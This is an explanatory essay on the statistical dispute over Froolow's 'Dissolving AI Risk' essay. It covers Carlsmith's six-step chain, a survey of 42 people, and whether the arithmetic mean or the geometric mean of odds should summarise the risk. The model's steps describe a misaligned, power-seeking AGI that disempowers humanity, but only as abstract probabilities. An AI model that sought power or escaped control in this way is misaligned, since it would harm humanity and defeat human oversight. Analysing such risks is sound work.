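# The arithmetic versus geometric mean dispute over Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

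## What Froolow calculated, and why the choice of average mattered

There is more than one way to average different people's probabilities for the same event. The choice usually makes little difference, but it makes a large one when the probabilities run from well under 1% to nearly 100%. In October 2022 it became the centre of an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Alex Bates, a health economist who writes as Froolow, published an essay called *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The EA Forum archive (2022) dates the essay to 18 October.

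The essay estimates the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can, will permanently take power away from humanity with nobody able to control it. Froolow put the probability at about 1.6% if someone builds AGI. Commenters replied that the ordinary (arithmetic) average of Froolow's own simulation was 9.65%, and that decisions should be based on that figure.

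Froolow wrote the essay quickly for a contest. On 2 October, in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, Froolow (2022) told the forum about a plan to enter with a piece on uncertainty analysis, explaining the choice by "being entirely a one-trick pony". Uncertainty analysis is routine in health economics. An analyst who is unsure of a model's inputs runs the model thousands of times with different values and looks at the whole range of results.

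### Six steps and 42 respondents

Froolow first searched for models that set out the path to catastrophe step by step, with a probability on each step, and found essentially only one, Joe Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). It divides the path into six events and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain. Carlsmith's own numbers came to about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. Ten reviewers had put different numbers into the same structure.

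Froolow used a slightly modified version of Carlsmith's chain. The contest asked about the risk given that AGI exists, so Froolow dropped the first step, that building such systems becomes possible, and added one to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse. The table gives the average answers as geometric means of odds, which the essay uses throughout and which are explained below.

| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | All 42 | 14 experts |
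|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems (ones that do what people intend) are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
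| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Same risk, asked for directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The respondents were volunteers from the forum, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. The "experts" were those who described themselves as fully or marginally expert. Most of the gap between the experts and everyone else comes from the fifth step, on whether people could still contain an AGI that had begun to seize power.

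The survey was hurried, and Froolow openly acknowledges its faults. Respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant. Some allowed for the chance of another disaster striking first and some did not. Seven expected AGI only after 2070, although the contest assumed it would arrive by then. When Froolow (2022) asked for volunteers in *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* on 9 October, forum user Thomas Kwa raised a further problem with the fifth step. Kwa had answered 70%, but would have given more than 80% for a sufficiently capable misaligned AI, because the first AGI deployed may well be too weak to take over.

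Froolow changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%, reasoning that nobody who gave those answers meant absolute certainty. Without this change, he could not have averaged the answers properly, because some would have had odds of zero or infinity. The essay admits that an answer of 99.9%, which he left unchanged, therefore counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

### Synthetic estimates

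The next stage comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that inspired the essay's title. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between high estimates of the number of alien civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. Those estimates come from the Drake equation, which multiplies many uncertain factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of each factor, picked one per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. The results varied so widely that a high average number of civilisations was compatible with a good chance that there are none. Froolow borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God tosses a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, but seeing no aliens would be unsurprising because there is a 50%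 chance that none exist.

Froolow treated the survey in the same way. For each of the six steps, a spreadsheet drew one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers to produce a synthetic estimate. It repeated this 5,000 times. One synthetic estimate might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment, because the method treats answers to different steps as unrelated. Each synthetic estimate is a probability, whereas the Drake equation yields a number of civilisations.

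Froolow explains that the totals are lopsided because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. Suppose that 60% is a typical answer at every step. Six such answers multiply to a total of about 5%. If one of the six is 10% instead, the total falls to 1.3% even if another is 100%. With six draws there are six chances to hit a low answer, so very low totals are common.

About half of the 5,000 synthetic risk estimates fell below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow uses "world" to mean a possible state of affairs with its own level of risk, and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

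Several checks suggest that this shape isn't a quirk of the spreadsheet. When Froolow used only the experts' answers, or Carlsmith's and his reviewers' numbers adjusted to fit the contest question, 35% to 40% of the estimates still fell below 3%. When he used Carlsmith's own numbers and randomly varied each by no more than 1%, the lopsidedness almost disappeared. So the low totals come from wide disagreement over the individual steps. It is unclear whether that disagreement reflects something about the world or only about the people who filled in the form, and Froolow names this as the weakest part of the argument.

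### Three figures from one survey

Reducing 5,000 estimates to one number requires choosing an average. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value when they are sorted. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability, p, into odds, p/(1 − p), which is the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% becomes odds of 1, and 10% becomes odds of 1/9. The calculation then multiplies the odds from all n estimates together, takes the nth root, and converts the resulting odds, o, back into a probability with o/(1 + o).

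For example, forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50% have an arithmetic mean of 20.3% and a median of 10%. Their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, which multiply to 1/891. The cube root of that product, about 0.104, is the geometric mean of odds, which converts to a probability of 9.4%. If the smallest forecast drops from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean only falls to 20.0% and the median stays at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to the equivalent of 2.2%.

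Froolow regards this sensitivity as a virtue. Changing a forecast from 99% to 99.99% barely affects the arithmetic mean, although it makes the implied chance of being wrong a hundred times smaller. The change has a larger effect on the geometric mean of odds.

The three figures at the centre of the dispute all come from the same survey:

- **18.7%.** Average the answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply the six averages.
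- **1.6%.** Make the 5,000 synthetic estimates first, then take the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 totals. (The spreadsheet could not manage a 5,000th root, so this is a close approximation.)
- **9.65%.** Take the arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 totals.

The median of the totals must lie just under 3%, since about half of them do.

Froolow presents 18.7% as the answer from ignoring uncertainty and 1.6% as the answer from taking it into account, but some of this nearly twelvefold gap comes from the stage at which Froolow took the average. The geometric mean of odds is pulled towards 0% or 100%, whichever the forecasts are near. For two answers of 50% and 99.9% it gives 96.9%, where the arithmetic mean gives about 75%. Answers to the single steps tend to be high, so averaging them this way pushes the product up. The six-step totals are mostly close to zero, so averaging those pushes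 the result down. The arithmetic mean is not pulled in this way, and its defenders value it because uncertainty about independent steps does not change it.

### What hung on the choice

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the contest. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) gave a 15% probability that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. They offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75%. They described their probabilities as fair betting odds, at which they would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against.

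By that scale, 1.6% was a huge change, well within the range set for the largest prize. 9.65% was not a major change, since it was only somewhat lower than the fund's own figure and inside the 7% to 35% range. The money was for changing the fund's mind, which a low number from a spreadsheet would not have done by itself. But even someone who accepted everything else in the essay had to choose an average before knowing whether its conclusion was radical or ordinary.

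The fund never decided, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement directing entrants to a new contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The essay was one of 135 submissions to that contest and won a third prize of $25,000. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and added in the comments that the winners had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The choice of average also remained in dispute. Zach Stein-Perlman commented under the same announcement that the headline figure should have been the arithmetic mean, which he rounded to 9.7%.

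All of these numbers are based on the opinions of 42 people in October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For comparison, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the third poll of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. Half of the respondents put the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, saying that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

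Some commenters objected to the structure of the model, a more basic issue than the choice of average. They argued that catastrophe can happen in many ways, while safety requires a long run of things to go right, so multiplying six probabilities will underestimate the risk however the results are summarized. Froolow accepted that the model's structure was uncertain and promised a separate essay about it. The dispute over averages takes the six steps as given and is about what single probability, if any, follows from them.

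## The case for the arithmetic mean: uncertainty about independent steps leaves the expected risk unchanged

Someone who is unsure how dangerous AGI is can still estimate the overall probability of catastrophe by weighting each possible level of risk by the probability that it is the true one, then adding up the results. This sum is the expected risk, which is an arithmetic mean. The commenters who preferred 9.65% to 1.6% thought that people should bet and spend money according to the expected risk. They also pointed out that uncertainty about the six steps doesn't reduce it, provided that the uncertainties are independent of each other.

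### The product rule

Take a chain of two steps. Let X be the probability of the first step and Y the probability of the second, given the first. We are unsure of both. X might be x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and Y might be y₁, y₂ and so on, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. If X and Y are independent, the combination of xᵢ and yⱼ has probability pᵢqⱼ. Writing E for an expected value, we get:

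E[XY] = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢyⱼpᵢqⱼ = (Σᵢ xᵢpᵢ)(Σⱼ yⱼqⱼ) = E[X] E[Y]

The middle step just regroups the terms. The result depends only on the two means, so how widely X and Y vary around them doesn't affect it. The same argument extends, one factor at a time, to all six.

For example, suppose we know that each of two steps has a probability of 50%. The probability of both is then 25%. Now suppose instead that each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, which keeps its mean at 50%. The four possible combinations are equally likely, and their products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The mean of these products is still 25%, but the median is 9% and the geometric mean of odds is about 12.5%. The mean doesn't change because the 81% product is 56 percentage points above 25%, which offsets the combined shortfall of the other three.

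The arithmetic mean is taken over thousands of synthetic estimates, and the few in which nearly every answer is high offset the many low ones. This is true even though, as Froolow correctly noted, a high answer can't offset a low one within a single estimate. Froolow's illustration used a typical answer of 60% at all six steps, which gives a total of 4.7%. If each answer is instead 30% or 90% with equal probability, about two thirds of the totals fall below 2%, much like the lopsided results from the survey. The mean is still 4.7%, and more than half of it comes from the 7 combinations out of 64 that contain at most one low answer.

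### The check against the survey

One commenter pointed out that this made the simulation unnecessary for finding the arithmetic mean in Froolow's spreadsheet. As the number of synthetic estimates grows, their mean approaches the product of six arithmetic means, one for each survey question. Froolow did the multiplication and got 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation. He thought the difference came from questions that some respondents had left blank. Chance could also explain it, because the estimates vary so widely that the mean of 5,000 draws is uncertain by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

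With this figure it is possible to compare the two averages at both stages of the calculation:

| Average used | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply first, then average the 5,000 totals |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |

Using the arithmetic mean throughout gives almost the same risk with or without the uncertainty. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from using the geometric mean of odds, not from a fall in expected risk. The geometric mean of odds is higher than the arithmetic mean for the steps and much lower for the totals.

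When another commenter asked how the two figures could be so far apart, Froolow called the change of method between them "a tiny bit naughty". He had calculated the 18.7% by multiplying averages because everyone else, including Carlsmith, had implicitly calculated the risk that way.

A third commenter told Froolow that either most respondents' answers were too high or the probability of catastrophe was much more than 1.6%. Froolow replied that the answers were too high. He argued that respondents had gone wrong by giving single probabilities when they should have been uncertain about them, and that in a chain like Carlsmith's, uncertainty on the low side compounds while uncertainty on the high side has little effect.

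The product rule is a problem for this answer, because replacing a firm 60% with a range of values whose mean is 60% leaves the expected risk unchanged. Froolow might respond that people report the value they find most likely, which can be higher than the mean. Someone whose most likely value is 97% can be too low by at most 3 points, but too high by much more. That would be a reason to lower the answers, but Froolow would have to show it for each step. The survey also asked for probabilities, and a respondent who has already allowed for their doubts in giving a probability shouldn't subtract for them again.

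### A minimum for the expected risk

The essay's results also put a lower limit on the expected risk. Its simulation gives a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. As a commenter pointed out, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the probability of catastrophe. The expected risk is therefore above 1.6%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

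Other figures from the essay raise the minimum further. Around 5% of the worlds have a risk of 50% or more, which contributes at least 2.5%. Another 2.6% have a risk between 35% and 50%, which contributes at least 0.9%. The total is at least 3.4%, which is above the 3% threshold for the contest's largest prize and excludes any risk from the other 92% of worlds.

The argument depends on taking the word "world" literally. If we have some probability of living in each world, and each world has its own probability of catastrophe, the laws of probability require us to multiply the two for each world and add up the results. Froolow takes the word literally when he concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. To defend 1.6% as the overall probability, he would have to treat the same 5,000 numbers as something else, such as the opinions of 5,000 imaginary forecasters.

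*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that high-risk worlds pull up the simple mean, each one offsetting many low-risk worlds "unless you statistically correct for that effect". Such a correction seems unjustified. A world with a 50% risk is fifty times as likely to end in catastrophe as a world with a 1% risk, so it should count fifty times as much.

### The button

The most detailed case for the arithmetic mean came from Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no connection to the contest or its judging. His first objection used two coin tosses. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, and if it lands tails, the second coin has a 1% chance. Overall, the second coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, which is the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is just under 10%, and it is also just under 10% for tails,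 so the two probabilities don't add up to 1.

This objection was to a method that Froolow hadn't used. He had taken the geometric mean of the odds, and the geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds, or 50%, as another commenter showed. The misunderstanding was easy to make, because the essay's main text said only "geometric mean" and the mention of odds was in a footnote. Froolow changed the wording throughout, and Rheingans-Yoo agreed that this dealt with some of his concerns.

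The first coin example gave the right answer because its two possibilities were equally far from 50%, on opposite sides. Rheingans-Yoo therefore gave a second example without that symmetry. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. You win only if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. You can press a button that pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose.

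The arithmetic mean of 1% and 49% is 25%. At that probability, pressing the button has an expected gain of 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5, so pressing is the better choice. The odds for the two cases are 1/99 and 49/51, and their geometric mean is about 0.0985, which converts to a probability of 9%. (Rheingans-Yoo gives 9.85%, but that is the odds before conversion.) Pressing has a positive expected gain only if the chance of winning is above 20%, so someone who relied on the 9% would expect to lose about $11 by pressing and would refuse.

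They would be making a mistake. If many people each played once with a fresh pair of coins, and half of the B coins were of each kind, about a quarter would win and the average player would come out $5 ahead. Rheingans-Yoo set aside the possibility of learning more about coin B before deciding, which could be valuable, but 25% is the right probability of winning for someone who has to decide now.

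The game also shows a more general weakness of the geometric mean of odds, which is that it depends on which unknown we use to divide up the possibilities. Suppose you toss coin A first and keep it covered. If it is heads, your chance of winning is 50%, because you still don't know which kind of coin B is. If it is tails, your chance is zero. The arithmetic mean is still 25%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 9% to zero, even though the game is the same. The geometric mean is therefore no guide to whether to press the button.

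The same reasoning applies to the survey. Suppose someone believes Froolow's simulation and treats 1.6% as fair betting odds. They would sell a ticket for $1.60 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, assuming the bet could still be settled. But according to the simulation they believe, the ticket's expected payout is $9.65.

Rheingans-Yoo thought geometric means were reasonable for pooling several experts' estimates of one quantity. He proposed doing that first, then carrying the uncertainty in all the quantities through the calculation, and taking the arithmetic mean only at the end. This procedure doesn't obviously give 9.65%. If we pool the answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds and treat the results as the means for the six steps, their product is 18.7%, however much uncertainty we put around them.

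He also noted that the ratio between the two averages grows as more uncertain factors are multiplied together. Suppose experts put the probability of a step at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the range he used. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%, nearly four times the geometric mean of odds, which is about 1%. With two independent steps like this, the arithmetic mean is nearly fourteen times the geometric mean. The choice of average therefore matters much more for a chain of six steps than for a single forecast.

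### Scoring the forecast

A probability can be tested with a bet at fixed odds, but forecasters more often use scoring rules, which penalize a forecast by how far it was from what happened. A footnote to the essay originally suggested that the simple mean was right for ordinary bets, but the geometric mean of odds was right under the two most common scoring rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

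For real alternative worlds, this is wrong. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast, q, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a world with risk p, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Averaging this over all the worlds simply replaces p with the mean risk, m:

m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = (q − m)² + m(1 − m)

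The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is q = m, the arithmetic mean. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q), which again doesn't depend on the spread of the worlds and is lowest at q = m.

If the simulated worlds and their probabilities are correct, a forecast of 9.65% has an expected Brier score of 0.087, and a forecast of 1.6% has an expected score of 0.094. The expected logarithmic penalties are 0.32 and 0.41. The difference is larger under the logarithmic rule because it gives a very large penalty when something happens that the forecaster thought very unlikely.

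When a commenter questioned the footnote, Froolow apologized, withdrew it, and added in a note that he had "no idea" what he had meant to say. The result assumes that the worlds are real alternatives with the right probabilities. If the numbers are instead people's fallible forecasts, a different average may score better, and the only way to tell which is to check a record of past forecasts.

### Where the comparison with aliens fails

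Almost a year later, when Schukraft announced the essay's prize, Ted Sanders, another entrant in the contest, was surprised by the choice. He thought it made perfect sense to dissolve the Fermi paradox by distinguishing the expected number of civilisations from the probability that there are none, since both can be high at once, as in Scott Alexander's example of God tossing a coin. Sanders saw no such distinction when the quantity being averaged is itself a probability.

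A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so if we count it as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is its probability. That expected value can't be high when the probability is low, whereas the expected number of civilisations can be high even when there is a low probability that any exist. A commenter on the original essay had made the same point by changing what God's coin decides. If heads means a 33% risk of extinction and tails means 3%, the overall risk is 18%, and the mean isn't misleading.

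The part of the Fermi argument that applies to AI risk supports the arithmetic mean. The 50% chance of no aliens in Alexander's example is an average over two possible worlds, one where the chance of no aliens is 0% and one where it is 100%. The corresponding figure for AGI is the probability of no catastrophe, which averages about 90% over Froolow's 5,000 estimates.

Sanders at first called the geometric mean "a sleight of hand" that produced a lower number without any new information, because he thought Froolow had divided up a probability arbitrarily. After rereading the essay, he added that the method made more sense to him, since the numbers being averaged came from different people's forecasts. That answers his objection that the division was arbitrary, but it doesn't justify the comparison with the Fermi paradox.

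Zach Stein-Perlman, who told Sanders he preferred 9.7% as the headline, also called the geometric mean of odds "an irrelevant statistic" because it breaks down unless very few of the possible risks are close to 0% or 100%. A single estimate of zero can make the whole average zero, which Froolow had avoided only by changing such answers to 1%. In a separate comment, Stein-Perlman described the essay as "methodologically doomed", though he later said he hadn't read most of it.

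In a second edit, Sanders wrote that the argument over averages had distracted people from a bigger error, the assumption that the steps are independent. The product rule also depends on that assumption, so if respondents' answers to different steps tend to rise and fall together, 9.65% is not the expected risk either.

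## The case for pooling by the geometric mean of odds, and what the survey shows about it

Froolow used the geometric mean of odds because it is well supported as a way to pool forecasts, or combine several people's probabilities for the same event into one. The essay links to a September 2021 forum post by Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, that recommended this method as the default. Sevilla gave theoretical reasons but put more weight on tests against real outcomes.

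### Sevilla's argument

Sevilla wanted a pooled forecast to respond to people who are very confident. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and would be about the same if the insider said 1 in 10,000, so the strength of the insider's evidence makes almost no difference. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. A commenter objected that the insider in this example is better informed, and so should get more weight whichever average we use. Sevilla thought the example worked just as well with two equally knowledgeable experts.

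The geometric mean of odds also agrees with Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If n forecasters with odds o₁ to oₙ agree on L, then:

(Lo₁ × Lo₂ × … × Loₙ)^(1/n) = L × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The left side is the result of updating each forecast and then pooling them, and the right side is the result of pooling them and then updating. With the arithmetic mean, the two orders can give different results. For forecasts of 10% and 50% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, pooling first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 79%. Updating first gives 50% and 90%, whose mean is 70%. The geometric mean of odds gives 75% in either order.

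The same commenter thought this property was a defect, because new evidence should change how much we trust each forecaster. In the example, suppose the evidence has a 90% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 10% chance if it won't. The forecaster who said 50% then gave the evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and the one who said 10% gave it only 18%. If we weight their updated forecasts in proportion to those chances, the arithmetic mean is 79%, the same as if we average the original forecasts and then update. So the arithmetic mean can agree with Bayes' rule too, if the weights change with the evidence.

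Eric Neyman, who has co-written a paper on pooling, pointed out that each average suits a different scoring rule. Someone who knows nothing about the two forecasters could pick one at random. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean of 30% improves on the average score of a random pick by 0.04, whether or not the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, improves on it by 0.11 either way. Under each rule, no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. Neyman still expected the geometric mean of odds to do better in practice under both rules.

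### How the averages have performed

Sevilla's main evidence was a 2014 test by Ville Satopää and five co-authors, who used forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the arithmetic mean or the median. It did better still when the researchers pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. A 1978 experiment by David Seaver found little difference between the two means, but its participants' probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the choice matters less.

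A commenter on Sevilla's post then ran a larger test on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In this test, lower scores are better.

| Average | Brier score, recent forecasts count more | Log score, recent forecasts count more | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
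| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean of the raw probabilities did slightly better than either. This was surprising because that last method is inconsistent. In the comments on Sevilla's earlier post *Aggregating forecasts*, a reader had shown that if Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%, the method yields an 89% chance of rain and a 4.5% chance of no rain, which don't add up to 100%. The inconsistency pulls every forecast down, which helped on Metaculus because the site's users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". When Sevilla reversed all the questions, so that "yes" became "no", the method did much worse. He later reran the original comparison, found that the method no longer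 had an advantage, and stopped recommending it.

The weights mattered more than the choice of average. The arithmetic mean with extra weight on recent forecasts did better than the geometric mean of odds with equal weights.

Part of the geometric mean's advantage may also come from forecasters being too cautious. The geometric mean usually gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean, so it tends to do better when forecasts are too close to 50%. A later test by Sevilla, on 899 Metaculus questions, supports this explanation. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the log scores (lower is better) were 0.370 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. After he extremized each by roughly the amount that worked best for it, the scores were 0.350 and 0.355, so most of the gap disappeared.

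Recent tests on AI forecasters don't show a clear winner. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) formed 1,121 pairs of AI models and checked how often a pair's pooled forecast did at least as well as a stronger model outside the pair. The arithmetic mean did so for 70 pairs and the geometric mean of odds for 52. On a looser test, coming within 5% of the stronger model's Brier score, the geometric mean succeeded for 375 pairs and the arithmetic mean for 345. A weighted sum of the two probabilities, with weights learned from other questions, did far better than either mean, succeeding for 315 pairs on the strict test and 730 on the looser one. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found that a neural network trained to combine forecasts did better than the standard averages. For repeated forecasts by the same AI system, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic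 Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, didn't consistently beat the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean of odds looks like a reasonable default for pooling human forecasts when there is nothing better to go on. It's less clear that this applies to Froolow's survey, because the tests used many questions with known outcomes, while the survey concerns a single event and its respondents have no track record on anything like it.

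### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper whose method Froolow borrowed, argued in the comments on Sevilla's post that no single average should be the default. He often preferred the arithmetic mean, particularly for calculating the expected value of a decision.

Suppose you can choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500. One expert puts the chance of winning the gamble at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and you should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and you should turn it down. If the second expert says 0.0000001% instead, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls so low that you would turn down the gamble even if the prize were 1,000 times larger. Ord thought this was crazy when one of the two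 experts still gives a 10% chance of winning.

Ord's next example favoured the geometric mean. If experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean implies that it will last about 20 years and the geometric mean about 100. Ord thought 100 years was the better answer, but he thought it better still to average the lifespans implied by the two estimates, 10 years and 1,000 years, which gives 505.

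In other cases, every average is wrong. A dealer gives a Jack, a Queen and a King to A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look only at their own card, and each says that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this if they held the King, so C must hold it and is certain to win.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example closer to ordinary forecasting. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip land heads, and each correctly says there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. The correct pooled probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so we can't pool them correctly without knowing how much evidence the forecasters share.

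Sevilla accepted some of this. In a second post, in October 2021, he kept the geometric mean of odds as his default but listed exceptions. The most important one for Froolow's essay is to use the arithmetic mean when the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, one model might assume that transformative AI will come from systems like today's language models, and another that it will come from emulated minds.

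Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, reach the same conclusion by working out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely. The right answer is 55%, the arithmetic mean, because only one of the readings applies. If instead two forecasters both start from 50% and reach 30% and 80% using independent evidence about the same claim, the right answer is 63%, which comes from multiplying their odds without taking the square root.

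### Forecasts or worlds?

The right average depends on whether Froolow's 42 survey answers are forecasts to pool or alternative worlds to average over. Forum user Linch thought the survey was closer to a set of forecasts and could see why Froolow had used the geometric mean of odds as a default. But he thought Froolow was much too confident that it was correct. Froolow agreed and said he had come across more strongly than he intended.

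In his discussion with Rheingans-Yoo, Froolow described his preference for the geometric mean as weak. He thought the choice depended on whether the numbers were still "forecast-y" after his processing or had become "outcome-y", in which case the arithmetic mean would be better.

The survey answers are forecasts, but it is hard to see the 5,000 synthetic estimates that way, because nobody gave them as forecasts and Froolow himself treats them as possible worlds. One commenter suggested treating them as the views of a much larger community of imaginary experts, but doubted that this worked. The totals implied by real respondents' answers tended to be higher, which suggested that people's answers to different steps were related.

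### Aida and Bjorn

Another commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary experts. Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps, so her overall probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% for each, so his is about 94%. The arithmetic mean of the two overall probabilities is 47%, while pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%.

The commenter thought such a large disagreement probably came from a general difference in how Aida and Bjorn see the world, rather than from six unrelated differences. If we learned that Bjorn was wrong about the first step, we should also trust him less on the other five. Froolow's method draws each answer separately, so it loses this connection. It would usually mix Aida's answers with Bjorn's, and even one or two of Aida's are enough to make the overall probability small. The arithmetic mean would fall from 47% to 2.6%, and the geometric mean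 of odds from 0.4% to 0.1%.

Froolow called this "unquestionably the strongest argument" against applying the method to AI risk. He still thought 0.4% was the better summary of the two experts' views, because the arithmetic mean in effect rounds Aida's one in a million up to about 1%. He also checked whether respondents' answers to different steps were correlated. They were more correlated than he would expect by chance, but this mostly involved the step about alignment, and he judged the correlation too weak to change his conclusions. This reassured the commenter, who added that the example was an argument against assuming independence, not for the arithmetic mean.

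The lowest answers were more clustered than this suggests. Froolow reported that five people gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. That makes 19 low answers out of about 250. If these had been spread randomly across respondents, we would expect fewer than one person to give three or more, but three people did.

### Four results from the same answers

A further commenter proposed a more direct check. If people's answers to different steps are unrelated, then multiplying each person's own six answers should give much the same range of totals as mixing answers from different people. Froolow did the calculation:

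| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic estimates (answers from different people) | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Individual totals (each person's own answers) | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Both averages are higher for the individual totals than for the synthetic estimates, as we would expect if some people are generally more worried than others. Unanswered questions may account for some of the difference. The synthetic estimates ignore missing answers, but if the spreadsheet skipped blanks when multiplying a person's answers, the effect was the same as entering 100% for those steps, which made that person's total too high. Froolow concluded that assuming independence might be lowering his result by about 50%, but he didn't think this was a serious problem when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude.

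The arithmetic mean of the individual totals, 17.3%, is slightly above the Future Fund's estimate of 15%. Someone who prefers that average and rejects the independence assumption would therefore have no reason to lower the fund's estimate based on the survey.

When the essay won its prize in 2023, Sevilla commented that its core fault was the independence assumption, not the choice of average. He thought Froolow should have pooled each respondent's total by the geometric mean of odds, though he didn't consider a survey like this strong evidence. He also argued that the arithmetic mean gives too much influence to people with high estimates. If one expert out of ten says 90%, the mean is at least 9%, even if the other nine say 0%.

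On these data, Sevilla's method gives 2.3%, which is still below the 3% threshold for the contest's largest prize. Assuming independence may be the worse error in principle, but dropping that assumption changes the result by a factor of less than two, while the choice of average changes it by a factor of at least six.

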